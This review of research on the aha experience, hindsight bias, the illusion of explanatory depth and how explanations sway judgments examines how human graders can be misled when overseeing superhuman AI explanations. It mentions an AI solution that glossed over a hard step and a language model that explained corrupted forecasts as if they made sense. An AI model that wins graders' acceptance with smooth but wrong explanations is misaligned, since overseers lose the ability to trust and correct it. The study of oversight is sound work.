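Graders can use other signs of truth besides ease of understanding. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) lists what people consider when they evaluate a claim: whether it fits with other things they know, is consistent and plausible, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others, and comes from a credible source. Graders of superhuman explanations often have trouble with several of these because they know little that bears on the claim, can't assess the evidence, and may be the first to read it.

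### Solutions that arrive with an aha

Research on insight offers more direct evidence, because experimenters can compare how right and wrong solutions feel.

Topolinski and Reber (2010), in *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience*, explain the aha experience as a sudden gain in fluency. Someone stuck on a problem thinks slowly and with effort, but when the solution appears, they find it surprisingly easy to process. This gain produces both the pleasure and the feeling of being right, which is why the two usually come together.

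The account depends on the change in ease as well as on the ease itself. Reber and Unkelbach cite a supporting 1998 experiment in which people read real words, pronounceable nonsense such as HENSION, and unpronounceable nonsense such as STOFWUS, and later tried to say which they had seen before. They processed the real words most easily but most often mistook the pronounceable nonsense for something they had already seen. People expect to read real words easily, but the ease of reading HENSION is unexpected, and they interpreted it as familiarity. Other researchers found that ease affects judgments of truth especially strongly when it is unexpected.

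Difficult explanations can easily produce such a gain. When a reader who has struggled with the unit distance problem pictures the flattened lattice, the problem suddenly seems clear. On Topolinski and Reber's account, the reader should then feel pleasure and certainty whether or not the picture is accurate.

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue that the feeling of insight tracks correctness in practice, and that its purpose is to help people choose the right solution without consciously checking it. Mathematicians sometimes describe insight this way. Yitang Zhang, who proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other, said of his key idea, "I immediately realized that it would work". He then needed months to complete the proof. Such accounts are selective, though, because interviewers rarely ask mathematicians about ideas that felt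 just as certain and failed.

Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, studied wrong solutions as well as correct ones. They showed 70 students videos of 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. When students had an idea, they stopped the video, marked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they had an aha moment, and typed in their solution. Nobody told them whether they were right. Two tricks went unsolved. For the other 35, students proposed 1,778 solutions, of which 36.8% were correct.

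The average aha rating was 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones. Students were also more certain of their correct solutions. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions, or 37%, had a higher aha rating than the average correct one.

These results can roughly replace the invented figures. If about half of the correct solutions were above the average for correct solutions, then 50% of correct solutions and 37% of wrong ones came with a strong aha. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, a solution with a strong aha would be correct 57% of the time, so the feeling was informative. At the students' actual success rate, it would be correct only 44% of the time, so a student who trusted every strong aha would have been wrong more often than right.

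An earlier experiment by Janet Metcalfe, which Danek and Wiley summarise, gives a similar figure. She repeatedly asked people how close they felt to a solution. Their ratings jumped just before 76% of correct solutions and 52% of wrong ones. If correct and wrong solutions were equally common, a solution that followed a jump would be correct 59% of the time.

The most recent test is more favourable to the feeling in one respect, because correct solutions had higher average aha ratings than wrong ones even on puzzles that tempt people into a wrong approach. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four such puzzles and asked them to rate their aha from 1 to 5. One puzzle was to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. Correct solutions had higher average ratings on all four puzzles, but the difference was large for the coins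 (3.60 against 2.25) and small for one of the matchstick puzzles (2.52 against 2.11).

Wiley and Miller also asked students to write down the first move they thought of. The highest aha ratings came from students whose first move was already right. The traditional theory of insight predicts that the strongest ahas would come from students who started badly and then succeeded, because it holds that an aha comes from abandoning a wrong view of the problem. Wiley and Miller infer that people judge whether they have had an aha from cues such as how quickly the solution came and how pleased they are with it, rather than detecting insight directly. If so, an aha is a good sign of correctness only on problems where quick answers tend to be right.

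The choice of problems may also make the feeling of insight look more reliable than it is. In *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues accept that insight and accuracy are strongly linked in the laboratory, but point out that researchers designed many of these problems to produce an insight when solved correctly, so the link was bound to appear. They think it is too early to say whether it extends to political, philosophical or religious insights. The same doubt applies to explanations in advanced science, where the correct answer may be a long calculation that never produces a feeling of insight.

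### How to produce a false insight

If an aha moment depends on what a person already has in mind, an experimenter should be able to cause false ones by first planting a misleading idea. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues did this in two experiments with 150 people each, reported in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022).

Participants studied a list of ten related words, such as FLOWERPOT, SHOVEL and SEEDLING, and then solved four anagrams. One anagram was designed to mislead them. For example, it might contain the letters of ENDANGER, arranged to look as much as possible like GARDENER. The two words differ by only one letter, so someone who had just studied gardening words could easily see the wrong one. After each anagram, participants said whether they had an aha moment.

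In the first experiment, people gave a wrong answer with an aha on 37% of the trap anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the others. Half the participants saw one set of word lists and solved only 27% of the traps, while the other half saw a different set and solved only 4%. So even if every correct answer to a trap had come with an aha, false insights would have outnumbered true ones.

In the second experiment, Grimmer and colleagues tested the related word list and the misleading arrangement of letters separately and together. People had false insights on 24% of the traps with both, 12% with the related list alone, and 7% to 9% without a related list. The rate rose reliably only when a primed idea was combined with a stimulus that seemed to match it.

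False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, false insights had an average intensity of 5.8 and true ones 6.1 in the first experiment, and 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. A difference that small would hardly help a person tell whether a single insight was true.

Grimmer and colleagues conclude that an insight is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, which agrees with what Nahon and colleagues found for reading ease. This matters for graders because an explanation supplies much of the knowledge they use to judge it. If the ideas it introduces are misleading, a wrong conclusion that fits them can feel right, just as GARDENER did.

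The feeling can also come from something unrelated to the claim. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, had 300 people judge statements in which one word was an anagram. Half of the 26 statements were false, and participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram before they saw the answer. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a “dark side”*, gives the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". The statement is false because the islands belong to Australia, but unscrambling "Indonesia" can still be satisfying.

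People solved about 60% of the anagrams. They rated a statement as truer when they had solved its anagram, whether or not the statement was true. The effect was larger when they also reported an aha moment (d = 0.629). The insight was often genuine, because they had worked out the word, but they seem to have treated it as evidence for the whole sentence.

Two larger experiments used claims that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". In the first, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*) recruited 3,000 people in two equal batches, the second as a replication. In both batches, among people who solved an anagram, those who had an aha rated the claim as truer, but the effect (d = 0.23) was much smaller than in 2020. Participants reported the aha after rating the claim, so some may have reported one because they found the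 claim convincing.

The second experiment randomly assigned people to judge the claim either right after the anagram or ten seconds later. Ratings averaged 6.94 out of 12 without the delay and 5.98 with it. The delayed average was about the same as when people judged a claim before solving any anagram for it. This suggests that the effect of solving a puzzle fades very quickly, although the delay made no statistically significant difference to the effect of the aha itself.

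A grader might make the same mistake within a single explanation. A grader who enjoys working through the routine steps of a First Proof solution may carry that feeling into the hard step that the AI glossed over. But if the effect really fades in ten seconds, pausing before judging that step might remove it.

### Reading a solution instead of finding it

Most of this research is about people who solved problems themselves, while graders read someone else's solutions. In *"Aha!" is stronger when preceded by a "huh?"* (2019), participants tried to solve insight problems and ordinary ones, rated their aha experience, then saw the correct solution and rated it again. Seeing the solution raised the ratings overall, but the increase came from people who had first given a wrong answer. Ratings fell among those who had found the right answer themselves.

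Reading a solution can therefore produce an aha, and it does so most in people who couldn't find the solution. Graders of superhuman explanations are in that position by definition. But all the solutions that participants read were correct, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong one would have felt any different. Danek and Wiley, and Wiley and Miller, found higher aha ratings for correct answers, but their participants were rating their own solutions. It is uncertain whether this result carries over to readers, because solvers have usually tried and discarded other ideas before reaching their answer, while readers may not have considered any.

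In a related experiment by Topolinski and Reber, which Webb and colleagues describe, people saw an anagram or a mathematical problem followed by a solution. The solution seemed truer when it appeared sooner after the problem, even though the delay was unrelated to whether the solution was correct.

Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, which gives readers one advantage over solvers. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 and 97 do. The AI alignment researcher Jan Leike has used this to argue that people might be able to oversee systems that are better than them at a task.

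The argument supports felt obviousness as a sign of truth because the feeling can come from checking. Someone who has multiplied 89 by 97 and thinks "of course" has a very good reason to, and a wrong pair of numbers wouldn't have produced the same reaction. The more a grader's sense of obviousness depends on steps they have checked, the less often wrong explanations will cause it, which lowers the 30% in the Bayes example. The experiments on colours, repetition and anagrams gave people little to check, so they may understate how useful the feeling is to a careful reader.

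Leike grants that the rule has exceptions, and some are easy to find. It takes a moment to write a forecast about the year 2060 but decades to find out whether it was right. Anyone can count the twelve unit distances in a three-by-three grid of dots, but counting them doesn't show whether another arrangement of nine dots has more.

Checking a solution can also be easier than producing it and still be too hard. Some First Proof solutions took hours to check, and a grader without that time would have had to stop partway. Any feeling that the solution was obviously right would then rest partly on steps the grader had checked and partly on steps that merely read well.

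## The case that graders undervalue the obvious and reject the strange

Even if felt obviousness is a fair guide to truth, a grader who relies on it will reject some correct explanations. If 70% of correct explanations feel obvious, as in the Bayes example, a grader who accepts only explanations that feel obvious will reject the other 30%. Graders may also give too little credit to correct explanations that do feel obvious, because they think "anyone could have seen that." On this view, graders of superhuman explanations are mainly too harsh.

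There is good evidence that people call a solution more obvious once they have seen it, but much weaker evidence that they reject correct answers for seeming odd.

### How hard a problem seems once the answer is known

Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues (2022), in *How Difficult Was It?*, gave 120 Russian speakers word problems that showed three words and asked for a fourth that went with all three. For "chocolate", "truth" and "sorry" the answer was "bitter", because in Russian one can be bitterly sorry. Anyone who failed to solve a problem within a minute saw the answer, then said whether they had an aha experience and whether the problem had seemed difficult. People who had an aha experience on seeing the answer were less likely to call the problem difficult, even after the researchers controlled for how many participants had solved it. The researchers found no reliable link among people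 who solved the problem themselves.

The instructions may have produced part of this result, because they described the aha that comes from seeing an answer as the feeling "Oh, exactly! How didn't I understand it right away?" Someone who reports that feeling is already more or less saying that the problem was easier than it looked. Participants also rated difficulty only once, at the end, so the study couldn't show that their opinion had changed.

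In a later experiment, reported in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024) gave 160 people 55 puzzles each, in which the way a word was written hinted at a common phrase. For example, "knowledge" with a space in the middle stood for a gap in one's knowledge. Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty from 1 to 7 after five seconds, and again once they had solved it or seen the answer.

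When people had no answer of their own, a stronger aha at the presented solution went with a larger drop in rated difficulty. The effect was small, at 0.05 points for each point on the seven-point aha scale, or 0.3 points between the weakest and strongest ahas. The link also appeared among people who had solved the puzzle themselves, although the earlier study had found none in that group, but it was not reliable among people who had given a wrong answer.

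On average, seeing the solution did not make puzzles seem easier to people who had given no answer. Their mean difficulty rating was 5.54 before they saw it and 5.55 afterwards. Having just failed to solve the puzzles probably made them seem harder, which may have hidden a tendency for the solution to make them seem easier. A grader who reads an explanation without first attempting the problem has not had that failure.

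A stronger aha was also associated with liking the puzzle more. So a person can decide that a problem was simple after all without thinking less of it.

### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

In patent law, an inventor can be refused a patent because the invention seems easy. An invention qualifies for an American patent only if it would not have been obvious, before the application, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The reasoning is that obvious advances will come without the reward of a monopoly, so the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of one. But the examiners, judges and jurors who decide whether an invention was obvious already know what it is.

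In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested how that knowledge affects mock jurors. Participants read about a problem and the existing technology, in scenarios based on real patent disputes. Some also read one sentence that revealed the invention. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual instruction, and the solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. Another was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to mix salt into the plastic. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* gives the following results, with the baseball figures pooled from two identical studies.

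| Invention | Judged obvious without knowing the invention | Judged obvious after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball | 34% | 71% |
| Salted fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

Explaining hindsight bias to jurors and instructing them to avoid it did not significantly reduce the bias, and neither did the legal tests that courts have developed for that purpose.

Critics have pointed out that the two groups answered slightly different questions. People who didn't know the invention judged whether some solution would be obvious, while those who knew it judged whether that particular solution was. Someone could reasonably doubt that the lure problem had any easy solution and then change their mind on hearing of one. The participants also had only about a page of information, whereas a real jury would hear how long the inventor struggled and how the earlier technology fitted together. The experiments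 show a large shift in judgment, but some of it may be justified.

An explanation that feels obvious may still have been hard to find. The factors of 8,633, for example, look simple once someone has written them down. People are also poor at judging what others can work out without the answer. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3%. An expert who has just read a proof may overestimate how easily a colleague would have found it.

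The error may be larger in unfamiliar fields, where superhuman explanations will often come from. *The Road Not Taken*, a paper on how people evaluate innovations, argues that inventors in new areas face many possible paths with little to guide them. Someone who knows which path worked may find it hard to see why the others were ever plausible, and so may give the inventor too little credit for choosing correctly.

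Patent decisions can be biased towards "obvious" and still be too lenient overall. The usual complaint is that the patent system lets through too many trivial inventions. Mandel argues in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the standard is both too high and too low, because the law doesn't define how large an advance has to be. Graders asked to score "insight" or "originality" without a definition have the same difficulty, and the differences in leniency between them could be larger than the effect of hindsight.

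### Whether readers look down on what is easy

Obviousness counts against an invention under patent law, but readers who are free to decide for themselves don't always treat it as a fault.

Academic readers seem to mark down very simple prose. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers in easier language without changing the content. Thirty-two management academics each read one version of every section and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1.

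The two hard versions scored slightly lower than the originals, though (3.6 and 4.1, compared with 3.9 and 4.3). The easy versions were much simpler than anything in the journals, so the academics may have been reacting to prose that didn't sound like research. Armstrong called the support for his hypothesis modest because it came from only four passages and 32 readers.

If readers respect difficulty, they should be less inclined to reject what they can't follow. Armstrong took his hypothesis from a 1973 experiment in which an actor, introduced as the expert "Dr. Fox", gave a deliberately meaningless lecture on game theory to 55 psychiatrists, educators and other professionals. They rated it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense. Graders might likewise accept explanations they can't follow from an AI system with a strong reputation.

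Lay readers may even prefer obvious findings. In *That's completely obvious . . . And important* (Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota, 2001), students judged 398 findings from social psychology. According to *The Availability Heuristic in Judgments of Research Findings* (Shams, 2002), the findings that most students called obvious were the ones that other students called important, and students also thought those findings more deserving of further research. Shams contrasts the students with scientists, who tend to think an obvious finding isn't worth studying.

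The students may have been rating the importance of a finding's subject, while the scientists may have been rating how much the finding adds to knowledge. The finding that children need affection, for example, is obvious and concerns an important subject, but it adds little to what people already know. The link between obviousness and importance may also be unreliable, because Shams did not find it in a study of 83 students. Still, the 2001 result is evidence against a general rule that people look down on the obvious. A lay grader and an expert might give the same plain explanation very different marks.

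The students in that study, unlike Townsend's participants, could also tell real findings from false ones, and they accurately identified the real findings they rated as obvious. So these students, who treated obviousness as a sign of importance, also had some reason to treat it as a sign of truth.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Some evidence that people reject correct answers comes from those who already had their own. In the 2024 puzzle experiment, participants compared their solutions with the correct ones. They counted a wrong solution as right in 269 cases, with an average aha rating of 3.29, compared with 2.44 for the wrong solutions they admitted were wrong. Moroshkina and colleagues suggest that people who had a strong aha either missed the difference or thought their own answer was better. They also describe a 2016 experiment with magic tricks, in which people later chose between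 four explanations. Those who'd had an aha at a wrong idea tended to choose the explanation most like their own rather than the correct one.

These people were attached to an earlier idea, which isn't quite the same as finding the correct answer strange. A grader who could never have worked out an answer may have no rival idea to defend, but experts often have one, particularly if they wrote the answer key.

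The theoretical physics test is the clearest case of correct AI work being marked wrong, but nobody rejected those answers for seeming odd. Several of GPT-6 Astra's numbers did not match the answer key because the key was wrong. Chandra and colleagues had asked for numerical answers so that graders would not have to decide whether two differently written formulas were equivalent. An automated analysis of the answers also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the key had to allow for more than one.

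How a grader should treat a mismatch depends on how often the system and the key are each wrong. Suppose that their errors are independent and that they never make the same mistake. Astra failed 2% of the questions. If 6% of the key's answers were wrong (an invented figure), the two would disagree on about 8% of questions, and Astra would be right in 75% of those disagreements:

P(system right | disagreement) = (0.98 × 0.06) / (1 − 0.98 × 0.94) = 0.75.

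DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model, failed 46% of the questions. It would be right in only 7% of its disagreements with the same answer key. So blaming the system for every mismatch is sensible when the system is weak but a serious source of error when it is strong.

The physicists had a mismatch to investigate, but a grader who rejects a correct explanation because it feels wrong may have no second answer to compare it with, and so no reason to look again. Such errors are therefore hard to count, and their rarity in published work is weak evidence that they are rare in practice.

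### Value and truth

Graders can overestimate how likely an explanation is to be true and still underestimate its value. Mandel's jurors were deciding whether the inventor of a salted lure deserved a patent, and had no reason to doubt that the lure would taste of salt. Townsend's participants, by contrast, agreed with false findings about as readily as real ones. An explanation that makes its conclusion seem inevitable can cause both errors, because the conclusion then looks more likely to be right and less of an achievement.

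In Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment, people who had learned a scientific result trusted it more and found it less surprising. They would probably also have given it less credit as a discovery.

A grader who rejects correct work because it seems odd is wrong about whether it is true, and the same grader can also overrate other work. Relying on felt obviousness will lead a grader to accept some wrong explanations that feel obvious and reject some correct ones that don't.

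A single overall grade can hide these errors. Suppose a referee gives up to five marks each for correctness and originality. A smooth explanation of a wrong proof might raise the correctness mark from 2 to 4 and lower the originality mark from 4 to 2. The total would still be 6, so an experimenter who recorded only the total would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

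## Whether a reader who finds an explanation clear has understood it

Felt obviousness is most useful to graders when it comes from checking, and people can only check what they understand. If readers who find an explanation clear can usually find its weak step, their sense of clarity should help them tell correct explanations from wrong ones. Readers who only feel that they understand will accept both. Psychologists have compared that feeling with people's actual ability to explain things, often by asking about household objects.

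### What happens when people try to explain a zip

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the usual procedure for exposing the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe its steps:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
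2. They rate how well they understand each item on a list. The original list had 48, including zips and can openers.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of a few of the items (four in the original) and rate their understanding of those again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber, and give another rating.
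5. They read an expert's explanation, rate how well they had understood the item before reading it, and finally rate how well they understand it now.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation than before. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, notes that ratings fell little or not at all for facts, stories and procedures, such as national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta. One likely reason is that people test their knowledge of a fact while rating it. Someone deciding whether they know the capital of Hungary tries to recall it, but few people go through how a zip works before deciding that they understand it.

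People may also be answering an easier question than the one asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result, since "How does this work?" can mean either. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested a similar idea with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of a zip and an air pump, as in the original procedure, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical workings. The later drop in ratings was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller among those asked about physical workings, and it disappeared for the air pump. So a grader who says they understand an explanation may mean only that they know what it concludes. Asking more specifically whether they could say why each step follows might get a more accurate answer.

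The effect of explaining may also be smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. In the second experiment of *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 327 people rated their understanding of six devices. They then either explained one device or copied out a description of a room, and rated all six again. Copying lowered the ratings by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations, half as much as explaining did, which suggests that ratings fell by only about 0.20 in total after explaining. Rozenblit and Keil used a different procedure, though, and the drop in their original study may have been larger.

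People who explained one device also lowered their ratings for the other five. In a third experiment, with 264 people, the drop carried over between unrelated subjects, including zips, snow and the effect of trade with China on Americans. Wilson also found that explaining some devices lowered ratings for others. Trying to explain something therefore seems to reduce people's confidence in their knowledge generally. A grader who struggles to explain one AI answer might become warier of later answers, including those they understand.

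Most of this research is about things people already believed they understood, whereas a grader has just read an explanation. The closest equivalent in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure is the final rating, which participants give after the expert's explanation, but the procedure doesn't test whether that rating is accurate.

People can also feel that they understand something because they know that someone else does. Wilson describes a 2016 study by Sloman and Rabb in which people rated their understanding of invented phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the knowledge was easy to access. A grader who regards an AI system as an expert might also rate their own understanding higher. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, argues that illusions of deep understanding will grow as AI and other outside sources make answers easier to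 obtain.

### Photographs and brain science

Irrelevant material can also increase felt understanding. In *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes*, Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues (2017) asked people how well they understood 90 processes, such as how rainbows form. For a third of the processes, participants first saw a related photograph for one second. A photograph of a rainbow doesn't show how light bends inside raindrops. In three experiments, photographs raised ratings by 0.16 to 0.19 points on a six-point scale. In two others, which used yes-or-no answers, photographs raised the share of processes people said they understood by about 6 or 7 percentage points.

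Participants also responded faster after seeing a photograph, which fits the idea that the photograph brought related thoughts to mind more easily and that people mistook this ease for knowledge. A sixth experiment gave evidence that the photographs had not taught them anything.

These effects are small, and the participants weren't reading explanations. But Cardwell and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which uninformative photographs made people more likely to believe trivia claims, for example that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A picture in an AI explanation could therefore increase both a grader's sense of understanding and their belief in the conclusion, even if the picture were uninformative.

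*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes a 2008 experiment in which the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked participants to judge good and circular explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations of each kind also contained neuroscience jargon that added nothing to the logic. People without advanced training preferred the explanations with jargon. Other studies have found that people prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes or give the phenomenon an empty label. A model can easily write explanations with any of these features.

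The effect matters most to graders if it is larger for bad explanations than for good ones, because the two are then harder to tell apart. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes two experiments by Weisberg and others that suggest it is. In one, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones. In the other, people who compared a good explanation directly with a bad one generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

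Attempts to replicate this work have had poor results. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that several studies failed to reproduce an earlier finding about the persuasive effect of brain images. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists one failed attempt to replicate a related study of irrelevant scientific detail in written explanations. That attempt also found no reliable preference for good explanations over bad ones, a particularly strong effect in the original study, so it may have been unable to detect either effect. Irrelevant neuroscience may well make a written explanation more satisfying, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

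### Highly rated explanations and later tasks

Researchers have found a similar illusion with explanations of AI systems. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues showed non-technical users which factors had contributed to a model's individual predictions. The users felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

High ratings for an explanation don't show that it is useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which users were as satisfied with explanations that gave them no useful information as with ones they could act on. It also describes an earlier study in which people made less accurate decisions when given explanations of a model's predictions than when given only the raw data.

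Their own study, from May 2026, tested written explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. SHAP, a standard method, calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, raised or lowered a forecast, and a language model turned those figures into at most six bullet points. Explanations produced this way had earlier scored more than 4 out of 5 on plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility.

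The judges in the new study were two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so its results are at best indirect evidence about people. They made 2,730 judgments on 60 forecasts, with and without explanations. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and in every comparison below they also saw the SHAP figures. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
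|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if the inputs did | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week after five worked examples, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

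None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically reliable, but they are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit, especially in the fourth row. The explanations mostly restated in prose the figures that the judges already had, so they had little to add. A person who can't read a table of SHAP figures might gain more from the explanations.

Lukassen and colleagues corrupted some forecasts by changing the earlier weeks' consumption so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high. The language model explained these misleading forecasts as if they made sense. Judges who read the explanations recognised only half as many of the forecasts as unreliable.

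If "reliable" counts as accepting a forecast, the last two rows of the table give the hit rate and the false acceptance rate. With explanations, the hit rate rose from 95.0% to 98.3% and the false acceptance rate from 70% to 85%. Sensitivity was about 1.1 with and without explanations, while leniency rose from about 1.1 to 1.6. The explanations seem to have made the judges more willing to trust any forecast, without much affecting how well they could tell good forecasts from bad ones. The sensitivity figures are rough because the judges made so few errors on ordinary forecasts.

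Lukassen and colleagues also gave judges an explanation of a different week's forecast. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the wrong week's explanation and 3.95 with the right one. They conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text contains. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The increase with the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first experiment even the right explanation had no reliable effect on confidence when the judges already had the same data.

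All the explanations in the study came from a process that had scored well, so the study couldn't show whether better-rated explanations are more useful than worse-rated ones. Testing this would require explanations of varying quality, each with a rating and a measure of usefulness.

### Asking graders to explain it back

To check whether graders understood an answer, evaluators can ask them to explain it in their own words or apply it to a new case. Either task could show that a grader enjoyed an explanation without following it. The new case is probably the stricter test, because a grader can often explain an answer by rearranging its sentences. Explaining can also help graders understand. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which people often learned more by explaining material than by reading it twice.

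If a grader fails, though, the explanation may still be correct. Marking such explanations wrong would penalise correct ones that are hard to follow, which is the error described in the third view. It would be better to pass the explanation to someone with more expertise.

Graders who find that they can't explain an answer may not become more cautious about accepting it, either. An influential 2013 study reported that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two papers that tried to replicate this result, and both failed to. One is *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, by Walker and others. People may therefore realise that they understand less than they thought and still keep their opinion.

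Trying to explain something may make people defer more to experts. In an earlier study that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had tried to explain how an economic issue worked moved their opinions further towards the view of professional economists than towards an identical view from members of the public. Graders who fail to explain an AI system's answer might likewise trust the system more if they see it as the expert.

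The most serious limitation is that someone can understand a false explanation perfectly well. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed this with 149 German trainee primary teachers, most of whom knew little physics. One group watched a video that correctly explained force as the reason objects accelerate. The other watched a video that taught a common misconception, that a moving object stores force and stops once the force runs out. Both videos lasted a little over two minutes and had the same narrator, visuals and example, a golf ball rolling to a stop. The correct video explained that friction stopped the ball, while the false one explained that the ball had used up its force.

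Afterwards, both groups believed about equally strongly that their video was correct and that they had understood the topic. On a scale from 1 (strongest belief) to 5, the group that watched the correct video averaged 1.71 and the group that watched the false one averaged 1.66.

The students also took a test before and after the video. Some answers fitted the correct account of force, and others fitted the misconception. Students who saw the correct video raised their score for correct answers from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1. Students who saw the false one raised their score for answers that fitted the misconception from 0.34 to 0.65. The students seem to have learned the false explanation at least as well as the true one, though the two scores aren't perfectly comparable because some answers may be more tempting than others. An examiner who asked only whether students could apply what they had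 watched would have given both groups similar marks. Likewise, a grader who didn't know Larry Guth's paper could have explained every step of the First Proof solution that misquoted it.

Applying an explanation to a new case can reveal that it is false if the grader knows the right answer for that case from another source. If moving objects used up a store of force, a spacecraft coasting with its engines off should eventually stop, and many people know that it wouldn't. Graders of superhuman explanations will have fewer such cases, but there are sometimes small ones in mathematics. If an AI system proposed a formula for the unit distance problem (the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart), a grader could try it on nine points. A three-by-three grid has twelve such pairs, so any result below twelve would show that the formula was wrong, though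 a result of twelve or more wouldn't show that it was right.

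## Whether explanations from language models raise acceptance of wrong answers

Several research teams have given people correct and wrong answers from a language model, some with explanations and some without, and counted how many they accepted. Explanations usually led people to accept more wrong answers and more correct ones. The increase was often larger for correct answers, so in several experiments people became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones as well as more lenient.

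### Factual claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool people. The study's model, GPT-3.5, is now long out of date. It judged 78% of the claims correctly after reading Wikipedia passages.

People who read the model's explanations along with the claims judged 74% of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claims. But when the model was wrong, those who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw only the claims. Some readers of the explanations said they looked convincing, while others said they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted the model.

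Readers accepted 87% of the model's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. People who never saw the verdicts gave answers that matched 61% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones. Readers who saw the verdicts were therefore more lenient, but they were also better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones, with a sensitivity of 0.74 compared with about 0.25. However, each group had only 16 people, and no group saw the verdicts without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

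*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without explanations. Each of the 308 participants was given eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know that. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

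| What participants saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Sensitivity d' | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Sensitivity was negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the correct ones.

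An explanation raised leniency by about 0.25 whether or not there were sources. Sensitivity rose by 0.17 without sources and fell by 0.05 with them, but both changes are small enough to be chance. These results are close to what one would expect if a convincing explanation were no evidence that an answer is correct. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones without making them more lenient, even though participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time.

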